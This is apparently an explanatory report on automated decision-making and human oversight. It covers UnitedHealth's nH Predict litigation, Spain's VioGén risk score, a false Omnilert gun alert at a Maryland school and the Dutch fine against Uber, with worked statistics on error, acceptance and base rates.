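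UnitedHealth later got more time to produce the documents, citing the volume of data and records that went back nearly nine years, InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* reported. On 1 September 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) allowed the company to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops customers from challenging in court a price that a regulator has approved. The defence responds to the argument in the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that members overpaid for their plans because they did not get the claims review they had been promised.

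No court has decided whether nH Predict determined anyone's coverage, whether the target broke a contract, or whether the plaintiffs may represent other members. Georgetown Law's list of filings, which runs to 18 September 2026, includes no ruling on these points. A trial is unlikely before the end of 2027. In May, Magistrate Judge Elkins (2026) expected the case to be ready that December (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*), and she has since asked both sides to propose later deadlines.

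### What the "90% error rate" measures

The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* says in its first paragraph that UnitedHealth knows its AI model "has a 90% error rate", a figure that has spread widely. The figure is based on the plaintiffs' belief, stated later in the complaint, that more than 90% of denials are reversed on appeal or by a judge. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, likewise describes it as the share of challenged denials that were reversed, which leaves out every patient who did not appeal.

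Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials. Patients appeal 100 of them and win 90. The reversal rate is 90%, but the error rate for all 1,000 also depends on the 900 that nobody appealed.

| Wrong denials among the 900 not appealed | Wrong denials in total | Error rate for all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 9% |
| 20% | 270 | 27% |
| 50% | 540 | 54% |
| All | 990 | 99% |

In general, if *a* is the share of denials that patients appeal, *r* the share of appeals they win and *u* the share of unappealed denials that are wrong, the error rate is

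e = a × r + (1 − a) × u

Appeals show how many refusals were overturned, but not how many of the unappealed refusals were wrong. The complaint says only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If 0.2% of refusals are appealed and 90% of those appeals succeed, the overall error rate could be anything from 0.18% to 99.98%. The 0.2% is also a poor guide to these patients, because it comes from a study of a different market, the plans Americans buy under the Affordable Care Act. Across Medicare Advantage in 2023, according to Potter, patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of refusals to authorise care in advance and won more than 80% of the time. If those figures were exactly 12% and 80%, between 9.6% and 97.6% of all such refusals were wrong.

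People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make *u* lower than *r*. But some patients are too ill to appeal or have no relative to make the calls, and their denials may be just as wrong. Appeals can also be decided wrongly; Millam lost twice before a judge ruled for her.

UnitedHealth Group denies the 90% figure and says it appears to relate to the whole market rather than its own plans. Even an accurate reversal rate would measure the insurer's decisions rather than the software's accuracy. The software's error is the difference between the number of days of care it forecast and the number the patient needed. Still, an insurer that loses most of its appeals has good reason to suspect the denials that nobody appealed. It could have independent clinicians review a random sample of them. A sample of 400 would estimate *u* to within about five percentage points.

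A patient who wins an appeal may also face another denial soon afterward. One former case manager told Ross and Herman that a supervisor had her request new records immediately after a patient won, so that naviHealth could begin another review. Gary Bent, who was recovering from brain surgery, won two appeals in July 2022 and lost the third. He went home with a fever and was in hospital the next day, where doctors treated him for bacterial meningitis. The company said it may issue another denial because something that kept the patient from going home has been resolved, or because it disagrees with the outside reviewer.

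### Rules on individual assessment

American law already required insurers to consider each patient separately. In *Fox v. Bowen* (1987), a federal judge ruled that nursing-home patients have a right to an individual assessment of their need for daily physical therapy, and that Medicare's contractors may not deny claims using unauthorised blanket rules. Since January 2024, federal regulations have required Medicare Advantage insurers to decide medical necessity based on each patient's circumstances. A physician or another suitably qualified health professional must review any decision to deny care as medically unnecessary before the insurer issues it.

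The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, told Ross and Herman that insurers may use software to predict a patient's length of stay. But the prediction "alone cannot be used as the basis to terminate post-acute care services", and a clinician must reassess that patient before coverage ends.

The word "alone" leaves a gap, because a clinician can examine the patient, write up the findings and recommend discharge while knowing that an extension would hurt a performance score. An auditor who read only the file would see an individual assessment and might find nothing wrong. To detect the pressure, auditors would also have to ask how the insurer evaluates its staff.

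States have passed their own laws. Since January 2025, California's SB 1120 has barred health insurers from letting AI deny care on grounds of medical necessity, a decision it leaves to a licensed clinician. Such laws do little for patients like Lokken, because federal rules override most state regulation of Medicare Advantage.

CMS is testing AI-assisted review in traditional Medicare, which has seldom required approval in advance. The trial, called WISeR, began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies review requests for selected treatments that CMS considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and some knee operations. The trial does not cover nursing-home stays. Only a licensed clinician may refuse a request.

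CMS pays the companies a share of the money their refusals save, adjusted for the quality of their service. If a company's share were 10%, it would earn $500 for refusing a $5,000 operation and nothing for approving it. CMS can limit the damage by auditing refusals and penalising wrong ones, but the clinicians who judge each request work for a company that earns more by refusing.

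## Spain's police risk score for domestic violence

In Spain, a risk score that is too low can leave a woman with little police protection from a violent partner. The score comes from VioGén, a program the Interior Ministry launched in July 2007 under a 2004 law against gender violence. Police use it everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country, which have their own systems. By January 2025, police had used VioGén to make more than 7 million assessments of over 831,500 women.

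The score is a flag because it marks a woman for protection by others. It is also an instruction to the police, because each risk level comes with measures they must carry out.

### From the interview to the risk level

The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025) sets out the procedure that police have followed since 30 June 2025:

1. An officer interviews the woman and tries to check her account against other sources, such as witnesses, the accused man and police records.
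2. The officer, never the woman herself, fills in a form, marking each risk indicator "yes", "no" or "not known".
3. The program combines the answers and assigns a level: low, medium, high or extreme.
4. The officer accepts the level or raises it.
5. The police apply the protection attached to the level and send the result to the judge and the prosecutor.

The officer must finish a first assessment before the woman leaves the station, but can redo it for up to 72 hours. Only the last version goes into the case file.

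The Blavatnik School of Government's *Spain* (2025) lists the 39 indicators in version 4.0 of the form. They cover the violence itself, the man's history, the woman's circumstances and whether she thinks he could kill her. Each has a weight based on how well it has predicted further violence, and the program adds up the weights of those that are present. The ministry does not publish the weights. In an invented example, using a weapon adds four points, threatening suicide three and recent escalation three, and medium risk starts at six. If all three are recorded, the score is ten. If the woman is too frightened to mention anything but the weapon, the score is four and her risk level is low.

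Officers may raise the level if they see signs of danger that the form's indicators do not capture and think the woman needs better protection. They may also do this at every later reassessment. The protocol gives them no power to lower the level. They must carry out all the measures for the assigned level, and may add others. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) described the earlier version as allowing only increases too.

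The rule makes sense for one woman considered alone, because she could be killed if her risk level is too low, while a level that is too high uses police time unnecessarily. But that time is then unavailable to someone else, and an officer who is sure the level is too high cannot lower it to free up the time.

Officers have more influence over the questionnaire answers than over the final risk level. In January 2022, Lobna Hemid told police near Madrid that her husband had beaten her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. An officer clicked through 35 questions, and VioGén rated her at low risk. Seven weeks later her husband stabbed her to death. A New York Times investigation, which The Star reprinted in 2024, found that she was tired and wanted to end the interview. Neighbours had heard her screams but said the police had not interviewed them. An officer who accepts a score based on such an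 interview may have no evidence against it, so the failure is in the investigation rather than in deference to the software.

### Protection and reassessment

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The table gives the main ones.

| Level | Main protection | Later reassessments |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Safety advice, a 24-hour police contact number, calls or visits | Within 60 days if court measures are in force, otherwise 90 |
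| Medium | Occasional patrols at her home and work, an escort to court if needed, checks that the man obeys court orders | Within 30 days |
| High | Frequent random checks on the man's movements, a request for an electronic tag | Within 7 days |
| Extreme | Police protection in person around the clock, intensive monitoring of the man | Within 72 hours |

Police reassess the risk with a second form, which also counts signs of lower risk, such as the man keeping his distance. The risk level can therefore fall, although an officer cannot lower it directly. If the woman makes a new complaint or the man breaks a court order, the police go back to the first form.

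The intervals matter because the danger can change before the next reassessment is due. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* (2025) describes a woman in Benalmádena who reported threats from her ex-partner in January 2025. She died in a fire at her home three weeks later, and police arrested him. Her risk had been rated medium, with a follow-up due within 30 days. The new protocol requires the first reassessment of a medium-risk case within 15 days.

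### The score in court

Judges decide on restraining orders, and they receive the form's answers along with the risk level. In 2016, Stefany González Escarraman, a 26-year-old living near Seville, told police that her husband had punched and choked her. After an interview of about five hours, VioGén rated her risk as "negligible", which was then a level below low. She went to court the next day with a swollen black eye. The judge refused a restraining order, citing the score and her husband's lack of a criminal history. About a month later, he stabbed her to death while their children were there. Her family sued the state and won in 2020, on the grounds that the authorities had misjudged the danger and left her unprotected.

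The judge's two reasons may not have been independent. Version 4.0 of the form asks about the man's criminal record, and if the version used in 2016 did too, a clean record had already lowered the score before the judge counted it again. A judge who doesn't know the weights can't tell how much of the score comes from facts already in the file.

Sanz Gallardo (2026), in *AI that suggests solutions*, argues that this secrecy threatens judicial independence, because judges must be able to examine the information they base decisions on. She also argues that a label such as "low risk" acts as an anchor, pulling later judgments towards it. The list of answers gives a judge some protection against this, since it shows whether the police recorded a weapon or left ten questions unanswered.

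Judges sometimes depart from the score. María del Carmen Gutiérrez, who sits in Málaga's gender violence court, told the BBC that she sometimes grants restraining orders to women rated at negligible or low risk, and sometimes finds no danger in cases rated medium or high. Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, said that researchers had not systematically studied how the score influences judges or police. The Escarraman case shows that a score can contribute to a refusal, but not how often this happens. European law has a separate test for when a score counts as the decision itself.

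### What a 95% acceptance rate proves

The best-known figure about VioGén is that police accept its scores about 95% of the time. Eticas' *Auditoría Externa de VioGén* (2022), an outside audit by a Spanish organisation that studies the social effects of technology, traces the figure to 2014 work by Zurita Bayona. At the time, officers used a form with only 16 risk factors. Officials gave the New York Times the same figure in 2024, but it is not clear that they had made a new count.

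The 95% figure alone can't support the conclusion Eticas drew from it, that officers treat the score as more than a recommendation and hand over their agency to the system. Suppose police make 1,000 assessments and 60 of the risk levels are too low, given everything a careful officer could find out. Officers in one region study each case, while officers in another don't read the files and raise one level in twenty at random so that their supervisors see some changes.

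| Per 1,000 assessments | Careful officers | Officers who do not read the files |
|---|---|---|
| Levels that are too low | 60 | 60 |
| Of these, levels that officers raise | 48 | 3 |
| Other levels that officers raise needlessly | 2 | 47 |
| Levels accepted | 950 | 950 |
| Women left at too low a level | 12 | 57 |

Both regions accept 95% of levels, but the careful officers correct 80% of those that are too low and the others correct 5%. In general, if *p* is the share of levels that are too low, *c* the share of those that officers correct and *f* the share of the other levels that they raise needlessly, the acceptance rate is

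a = 1 − [p × c + (1 − p) × f]

Knowing *a* does not reveal *c*, which is the figure that would show whether human review works.

The acceptance rate does limit how many errors officers could have corrected. If officers raised 50 risk levels in 1,000 and 200 were too low, they would have missed at least 150. Where officers can only raise levels, the accepted cases also include every one in which an officer thought the level was too high but could not lower it.

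Some corrections may not appear in the rate. An officer who is surprised by a low level can go back to the woman, ask about the answers marked "not known" and run the form again. If the level then rises to medium and the officer accepts it, the record shows agreement, even though the officer's doubt led to the new result.

To estimate *c*, the ministry could have specialists reassess a random sample of cases without seeing the levels, then check how often the police had raised the levels that the specialists found too low. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI affects human decisions, proposes that people state their own decision before they see the computer's. Researchers used that order in the pathology experiment, and in police stations it would show how often officers drop their own higher estimate after seeing the computer's.

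*c* may well be low in some places. A commander in Seville said about 20 new cases arrive every day, and a police union said some officers are each responsible for more than 100 women. Eticas cites research suggesting that officers question the score less as their workload grows. Raising a risk level also creates work, since an extreme rating commits colleagues to guarding someone day and night. An officer in an overstretched unit has the formal authority to raise the level, but may not have the time to find reasons for doing so or the staff to provide the extra protection.

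An average can also hide unequal treatment. Nearly half of the 407 women in one study of VioGén were Spanish nationals. Suppose that officers assess 500 Spanish and 500 foreign women, and raise the risk level for 45 of the Spanish women and 5 of the foreign women. They accept VioGén's level for 91% of the Spanish women and 99% of the foreign women, and the overall rate is still 95%. If VioGén's level was too low equally often in both groups, foreign women would benefit much less from human review.

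Selective adherence is following advice more readily because it fits a stereotype. For example, an officer who believes that foreign women exaggerate might question a low risk level for a Spanish woman but accept one for a Moroccan woman. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested for this in three experiments with between 605 and 1,345 participants. People overrode an algorithm's advice when other information contradicted it, which is evidence against general automation bias. But they followed advice more often when it matched ethnic stereotypes.

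That selective pattern did not appear in the experiment with civil servants. They took part soon after a Dutch scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in the benefits system, which may have made them more careful. The experiments give a reason to check acceptance rates for each group, but they are not evidence that Spanish police treat foreign women this way.

### Harm after a low rating

According to Interior Ministry figures reported by the New York Times in 2024, about 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk reported further harm. These women were not necessarily rated wrongly, since some women at low risk will still be harmed. If "low" meant about one in seven, that rating was accurate, but most people, including a judge deciding on a restraining order, would not understand the word that way. The true rates are probably higher, because some women do not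 report a second attack.

The Times also analysed judicial reports, released almost every year from 2010 to 2022, that gave the risk levels of 98 women later killed by their partners or former partners. VioGén had rated 55 of them, or 56%, at negligible or low risk. Sanz Gallardo reports 55 of 247, but 247 is the total number of women killed since 2007 after a VioGén assessment, and the ministry refused to disclose the risk levels for that group.

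The 55 deaths among women rated at negligible or low risk are fewer than would be expected if the score were unrelated to the danger of being killed. About 83% of the 92,000 active cases in 2024 were at those two levels, so about 81 of the 98 women killed would have been expected there. The other 43 women were rated at medium risk or above, a group that made up about 17% of cases, so a woman in that group was nearly four times as likely to be killed as one rated lower. This comparison is rough because the forms and the mix of cases changed between 2010 and 2024. Women at higher levels also had more protection, which may have prevented some deaths and made the score look less accurate than it was.

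The ministry objects that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment, and that a different partner committed others. Both are fair reasons not to treat every such death as a scoring error. The first is weaker if the police were still reassessing the woman, because they should have detected the change in risk at a later assessment.

### The case for using the score

According to government figures, repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of gender violence cases to about 15% since VioGén began. Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who helped create the system and works for the ministry, says there would be more killings without it. AlgorithmWatch describes a case in Seville in which a man rated high-risk wore a tracking wristband. Police saw the signal moving quickly towards his victim's home and broke in as he was suffocating her with a pillow.

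The fall to 15% is encouraging, but we can't tell how much of it is due to the score. The program came with mandatory protection and follow-up, which might have worked with a simpler way of choosing whom to protect. The mix of women reporting may also have changed. Suppose 100 women in severe danger report and 40 are attacked again. Another 400 women then report at an earlier stage, in less dangerous relationships, and 36 of them are attacked again. The repeat rate across all 500 is about 15%, down from 40%, even though the police haven't prevented any attacks.

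López-Ossorio, González-Álvarez and Andrés-Pueyo (2016) tested the form more directly in *Eficacia predictiva de la valoración policial del riesgo de la violencia*, following the 407 women for three and six months. Over three months, the older form identified 85% of those who suffered further violence and correctly cleared 53.7% of the others. If 100 of 1,000 women were going to be attacked again, a form with that accuracy would flag 85 of them, miss 15, and wrongly flag about 417 of the other 900.

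The many false alarms were partly a design choice. The Interior Ministry's monograph *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja* explains that the first form should catch as many repeat cases as possible, and the second should then narrow them down. That order is sensible when missing a case can lead to a death and a false alarm only uses up some patrols. Still, two of the three researchers in the 2016 study worked for the police, and Eticas found that people involved in developing VioGén had done most of the research on it.

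Critics also have to say what would replace the score. Antonio Pueyo, a psychologist who advises the programme, says that before 2007 investigations relied on "the experience of the policeman". A young officer might never have handled a domestic violence case, and two officers could reach different conclusions from the same facts. A form requires both to ask about suicide threats and escalating violence.

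Research on other kinds of prediction supports Pueyo. In a 1996 review of 136 studies, the psychologists William Grove and Paul Meehl found that formulas almost always matched or beat experts' unaided judgment. López-Ossorio and colleagues measured the form's accuracy and stability and found the score informative, but they did not compare it with Spanish officers working without it. Their results therefore don't show how much better the score is than the judgment it replaced.

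The overrides could provide some of the missing evidence. Researchers could compare women whose risk levels officers raised with women who started at the same level and stayed there. If the first group suffered more attacks despite having more protection, the officers would have noticed real dangers that the form missed. Equal rates would be harder to interpret, because the extra protection might have prevented attacks.

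### Why killings are hard to predict

Killings are much rarer than repeat attacks. The ministry says that about 0.03% of the 814,000 women who had reported violence since 2007 were later killed. A program that rated every one of them safe from murder would be right 99.97% of the time but would miss every woman who was killed.

In March 2019 the ministry added a second calculation, the H-scale, which estimates the danger of a lethal attack. It can automatically raise the risk level and mark a case as having "special relevance", which warns the judge that the case could end in a killing. López Ossorio told AlgorithmWatch that there were then more extreme ratings and almost twice as many high ones. The new form also marks cases in which children may be in danger. In 2018, a father killed his two daughters seven months after police had rated the risk in their mother's case as low.

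Martinez, Garcia and colleagues work through the H-scale's figures in a conference poster. Partners or former partners killed about 53 women a year in Spain between 2014 and 2023, and only about 16 of them had reported the man beforehand. At its estimated sensitivity of 80%, the H-scale would give about 13 of those 16 cases the "special relevance" mark. But 10,956 cases carried that mark in an average month of 2024, so at most about one marked case in 840 would end in a killing within a year.

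As with other alarms for rare events, whether the score is good enough depends on what the authorities do with the cases it marks. Extra patrols for 11,000 women would be reasonable if the police had the staff, and would also prevent assaults that fall short of murder. Jailing 11,000 men before trial to stop 13 killings would mean locking up about 840 men for each killing prevented, almost none of whom would have killed anyone. When a marked case doesn't end in a killing, though, the protection may have saved the woman, so it is not always a false alarm.

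Improving the score would not help the 37 or so women a year whose partners killed them without any earlier report. Persuading more women to come forward might save more lives than a better formula, and their willingness to do so depends partly on whether they believe the police will protect them.

### VioGén 2

The government announced a major overhaul of the system in January 2025. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that officials called it a long-planned update. Police must now enter more information about each woman, and agencies can share it more easily. Each woman also gets a personal safety plan, and the police keep some complex cases under supervision before closing them.

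The new version has no "negligible" level. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad explains that the old label, literally "not appreciated", did not fit cases where serious attacks followed. A judge can no longer cite a finding of no appreciable risk, as the judge in the Escarraman case in effect did. But renaming the level does not by itself give women more protection. In November 2024, about 85% of more than 100,000 active cases were at the bottom two levels. If the new form sorts women much as the old one did, most will now be labelled "low", which makes the differences between them harder to see.

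Under the protocol, the officer makes the final decision, "in agreement or disagreement" with the program, but an officer who disagrees can only raise the risk level. The protocol also says that the program does not use machine learning, so its criteria do not change as new cases come in. That should make the program easier to audit.

According to a Blavatnik School of Government review, the ministry had promised more accurate predictions but, as of August 2025, had not released further technical details, so outsiders still had little to audit. Sanz Gallardo's 2026 critique repeats the 95% acceptance rate from Eticas. That figure dates from 2014, so it can't show whether officers review the new scores more carefully. López Ossorio has told the BBC that an external audit could endanger the women in the system. The ministry could avoid that danger by publishing totals: how many risk levels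 officers raised, for which groups of women, and how many women at each level suffered further violence.

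## A school gun alert that was cancelled but still brought the police

Unlike Spain's risk score, which can do harm by missing real danger, a gun detector at a Maryland school did harm by raising a false alarm, even though people caught the mistake within two minutes.

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, was waiting with friends for a ride home from football practice. Police cars pulled up, and officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. They found only the empty bag from the Doritos he had been eating. Tsui and Sottile report in *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* that Allen said he wondered, "was I about to die?"

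The school district and the county police confirmed the sequence of events in a joint statement, *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (Baltimore County Public Schools, 2025).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The gun detection system issues an alert. |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it. |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct. |
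| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives. |

### From the camera to the patrol cars

The district uses Gun Detect, a product of the Virginia company Omnilert that analyses images from ordinary security cameras. An alert is a flag, and two groups of people should check it before anyone calls the police:

1. The software searches the images for objects that look like firearms and estimates the likelihood of a threat.
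2. If the estimate passes a set threshold, Omnilert's monitoring staff look at the image and decide whether to forward it.
3. The district's safety staff receive the image, a short video and the camera's location, and either validate the alert or cancel it.
4. If they validate it, they notify the police. If they cancel it, nobody should take further action.

Principals and some other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness".

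The software at Kenwood put the probability of a gun at 90%, according to a lawsuit by Allen and three friends described in *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026). Omnilert's staff thought the image showed a gun and forwarded it. The district's reviewers saw that it did not, so human review had worked up to that point.

### How the cancellation got lost

The principal did not notice at first that safety staff had cancelled the alert, according to findings by Maryland's Inspector General for Education reported in The Baltimore Banner, a local news outlet. The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the student's hand. The cancellation came in another text, which someone studying an enlarged picture on a phone could easily miss. The principal said they tried to contact safety staff, and saw the cancellation only after the police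 reported that they had cleared the school grounds.

According to the district, nothing more happened in Omnilert's system after 7:06. The messages that brought the police were sent outside it. The lawsuit alleges that the principal sent a screenshot to the school resource officer, who forwarded it to the police. A screenshot does not update if the alert is cancelled. If the allegation is right, the police received the image that had misled Omnilert's staff without word that three people had recognised the mistake.

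Each handover also hid where the information came from. The officers who drove to the school were responding to "a report of a suspicious person with a weapon". Anyone hearing that would reasonably assume a witness had seen a weapon. The description omitted that the report came from software and that the alert was already 13 minutes old when the principal passed it on. A flag that the principal had received only for awareness had become an instruction for the officers to deal with an armed person.

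The police department as a whole had better information than the officers it sent. Ten of the 15 people who received the alert worked there, and one of them had helped to cancel the alert. But the precinct got its information by phone from the school resource officer. The reviewers could cancel the alert but could not control the response, because they could not recall the copies on other people's phones. Similarly, the air traffic controller at Überlingen repeated his order to descend without having heard that the other aircraft was descending too.

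### Whether the system worked as intended

Omnilert expressed regret but told CNN that "the process functioned as intended", because it was meant to have people check a possible threat quickly. The district also said the technology had worked as intended. Chaz Arnett, a law professor at the University of Maryland, called that position "quite frankly insane" in the Kansas City Defender's *Eight Police Cars Swarm a Black Teen, Guns Drawn*.

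The company's description fits the two minutes from 7:04 to 7:06. Software that must catch guns will also flag some objects that resemble them, and the district's reviewers are there to reject those. But Omnilert's staff had already verified a gun that did not exist. A company spokesperson told The Baltimore Banner that the image looked like a gun to most people, even when they knew it was not one. Allen, who said police showed him the image, thought it looked like a bag of chips. The company declined to release the image, so outsiders cannot judge whether its staff made an understandable mistake. The inspector general attributed the alert mainly to the position and angle of Allen's hand rather than to the bag alone.

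If reviewers cancel an alert and the police come anyway, the process for deciding when to send them has failed. Omnilert could fairly answer that the district chose who received the alerts and what recipients should do with them. But the inspector general found that the way phones displayed the alerts could lead users to miss a cancellation, so the product also contributed.

The district's rules were also unclear to its own staff. Its spokesperson first said that the principal had followed protocol by alerting the school resource officer, then clarified that principals should deal directly with the central safety office. Officials said administrators had been trained in person before the system went live, but they provided no attendance records, so the inspector general could not confirm this.

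### Retraining and later alarms

The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and hold training twice a year. The district accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained all administrators in November 2025. The police reminded school resource officers of the procedures for alerts outside school hours.

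On 7 November, an Omnilert alert brought police to Parkville High School, also in Baltimore County. WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school* reports that students were moved elsewhere while officers searched the building and found no weapon. It is unclear whether safety staff had validated the alert. If they had, retraining people to notice cancellations would not have prevented the search.

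Sending alerts to fewer people would address the cause at Kenwood more directly. Charles County, also in Maryland, sends them only to its security team, whose director told The Baltimore Banner that "Principals are not security experts". He said the district had had no false positives, but he also described contacting parents whose children had been playing with toy weapons, so he may not count those alerts as false. But a principal left out of the alerts might be the person closest to a real attack. A district could still warn principals quickly by telling them when an alert is under review and showing its current status on the same screen as the picture.

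In the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*, the students' lawyers recommend that the police dispatch system automatically record cancellations and that dispatchers be required to check an alert's status before they send anyone. They also want officers to know when a call began with an AI alert. These measures would have helped at Kenwood despite the principal's mistake, as long as the school resource officer told the dispatcher about the alert.

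Allen is Black, and his family suspects that race played a part. The inspector general found no bias and noted that the software looks at moving objects and does not consider race. Not considering race is weak evidence against bias, because software can make more mistakes about one group without using race as an input. A better test would compare how often the system raises false alerts for Black and white students who appear on camera equally often. Even that test would not show whether the people who handled the alert would have treated a white student the same way.

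The four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026. They seek damages and an order barring the district from using such systems until it has adequate procedures. They allege that officials introduced the technology "with no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools*). No court has ruled on the claims.

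### Why most gun alerts are false

Even very accurate software will raise mostly false alerts if guns are rare enough. Suppose a district's cameras record 10 million sightings of people, and one of those people is armed. The software detects 90% of guns and raises a false alert for one in every million unarmed people. On average it will produce

1 × 0.9 = 0.9 true alerts

9,999,999 × 0.000001 ≈ 10 false alerts

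so the share of alerts that are real is

0.9 / (0.9 + 10) ≈ 8%.

In general, if *b* is the share of people who are armed (the base rate), *d* the share of guns that the software detects and *f* the share of unarmed people it flags, the chance that an alert is real is

p = b × d / [b × d + (1 − b) × f]

If the software raised a tenth as many false alarms, about half its alerts would still be false, with ten false alerts for every nine true ones.

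The 90% in this example is the share of guns that the software detects, while the 90% in the lawsuit is the probability that the software attached to one image. That probability is trustworthy only if about nine in ten images with the same score show a gun. It can be far too high if the software learned from pictures in which guns were much more common than they are in schools.

In Baltimore County, Omnilert's monitoring staff filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts they forwarded between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required police notification. At those rates, out of every 10,000 objects flagged, about 400 reached the district and fewer than four required police notification.

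The students' lawsuit overstates the evidence when it describes more than 99% of the district's alerts as false positives. Matthews points out that some of the alerts concerned replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. An alert can be useful without leading to a call to the police.

Omnilert could reduce false alerts by raising the software's threshold, but it would then miss more guns. A student wounded in the January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville is already suing the company, alleging that its system failed to detect the attacker's handgun before he fired, WTVF reported. The student also alleges that Omnilert failed to disclose the system's limitations. SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief* notes that Omnilert could be liable for that failure even if the software worked as designed.

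### Acting on an alert that is probably false

An alert with an 8% chance of being real is still strong evidence, because in the invented district it raises the chance that a person is armed from one in 10 million to about one in 12. The example then adds a reviewer who confirms 95% of real guns and cancels 95% of false alerts.

| What the responder knows | Chance that the person is armed |
|---|---|
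| A camera has recorded the person | 1 in 10 million |
| The software has raised an alert | 8% |
| The reviewer has confirmed the alert | 63% |
| The reviewer has cancelled the alert | 0.5% |

Before the review, there are about 11 false alerts for every real one. Responding is worthwhile if it would prevent more than about 11 times as much harm in a real case as it would cause in a false one. When the alternative may be a school shooting, a sensible person could send help while believing there is probably no gun.

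A responder who reasons this way gives the alert no more weight than the evidence warrants, so this is not automation bias. A responder would show that bias by treating the alert as 90% certain just because that figure was on the screen, or by dismissing a cancellation without a good reason. After the cancellation in this example, the harm prevented would have to be more than 200 times the harm caused to justify a response. The principal was acting on something like the second row of the table when the fourth row applied.

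The principal's mistake was only partly automation bias. The principal could have read the cancellation on the phone, but had also watched the video and tried to contact the safety office. The officers had even less reason to doubt what they heard, since nobody had told them about the cancellation.

A more dangerous response needs a higher chance of a gun to justify it. Checking the video again or phoning a coach takes little effort, so even a small chance is enough. Pointing guns at teenagers can end in a death. Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026) reports that, according to the students' complaint, a departing officer thanked them for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem". An 8% chance may justify sending officers to look without justifying an armed confrontation on arrival.

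### How much reviewers differ

The 63% figure depends on the reviewer's skill. If the reviewer still confirms 95% of real guns but cancels only half of the false alerts, a confirmed alert has a 15% chance of being real. Omnilert's staff and the district's reviewers reached opposite conclusions about the same incident, although the company's staff may forward anything doubtful and leave the decision to the district.

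Research on another visual task suggests that such differences can be large. Police use facial recognition software to find possible matches, which a person should check before anyone acts on them. David Dobolyi of the University of Colorado Boulder and colleagues gave nearly 4,000 people a standard face recognition test and compared human judgments of faces with those of six systems. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) reports that people's ability varied widely, and that the systems' judgments were closest to those of the people who scored highest. For some systems, the level of agreement also depended on whether the faces were Black or white.

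Dobolyi concluded that an average person "may not be better than a specific model", so organisations should measure their reviewers' ability as they would a model's. The study measured agreement, not how many of the software's mistakes reviewers catch. Skilled reviewers could make some of the same mistakes, if the strangers the software wrongly matches also look alike to them. Reviewers help most when they are accurate and make different errors from the software.

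Recognising faces is also a different skill from spotting guns, so a school district would need its own test. It could mix staged images of real guns, replicas and harmless objects into the reviewers' ordinary work, marked so that nobody could send them to the police. The results would show how many guns each reviewer misses and how many false alerts each one passes on. The district would need a separate drill, including principals and police dispatchers, to test whether a cancellation reaches everyone who has seen the alert.

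## The Uber fine and Europe's requirement of human involvement

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824.99 million for Uber, after finding that the company's software cut drivers off from their work before anyone had checked anything. The fine is the second largest under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, after Meta's €1.2 billion fine in 2023. At Kenwood High School, by contrast, the police came even though people had checked the gun alert and cancelled it.

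The GDPR restricts solely automated decisions that seriously affect a person, meaning those made without meaningful human involvement, even when the decisions are correct. Two newer EU laws also require human involvement, partly in the hope that a person will catch the computer's mistakes. Experiments have found only mixed evidence that people do.

### How Uber's software shut drivers out

Uber's software tracked how drivers behaved on the road and how passengers rated them. When it flagged possible fraud, it automatically suspended the driver's account. Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, gives two examples of what the software could flag as possible fraud: taking an unnecessary detour to raise the fare, and accepting a trip without intending to complete it. The authority found that low ratings could also lead to a suspension and, if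 they persisted, to permanent closure of the account. In either case, the driver's income from Uber stopped immediately.

The incidents date from 2018 to 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, took them to the French regulator, CNIL. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the finding to the "complete absence of human intervention" in the process. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automated decisions. Uber has since stopped both violations, according to the authority.

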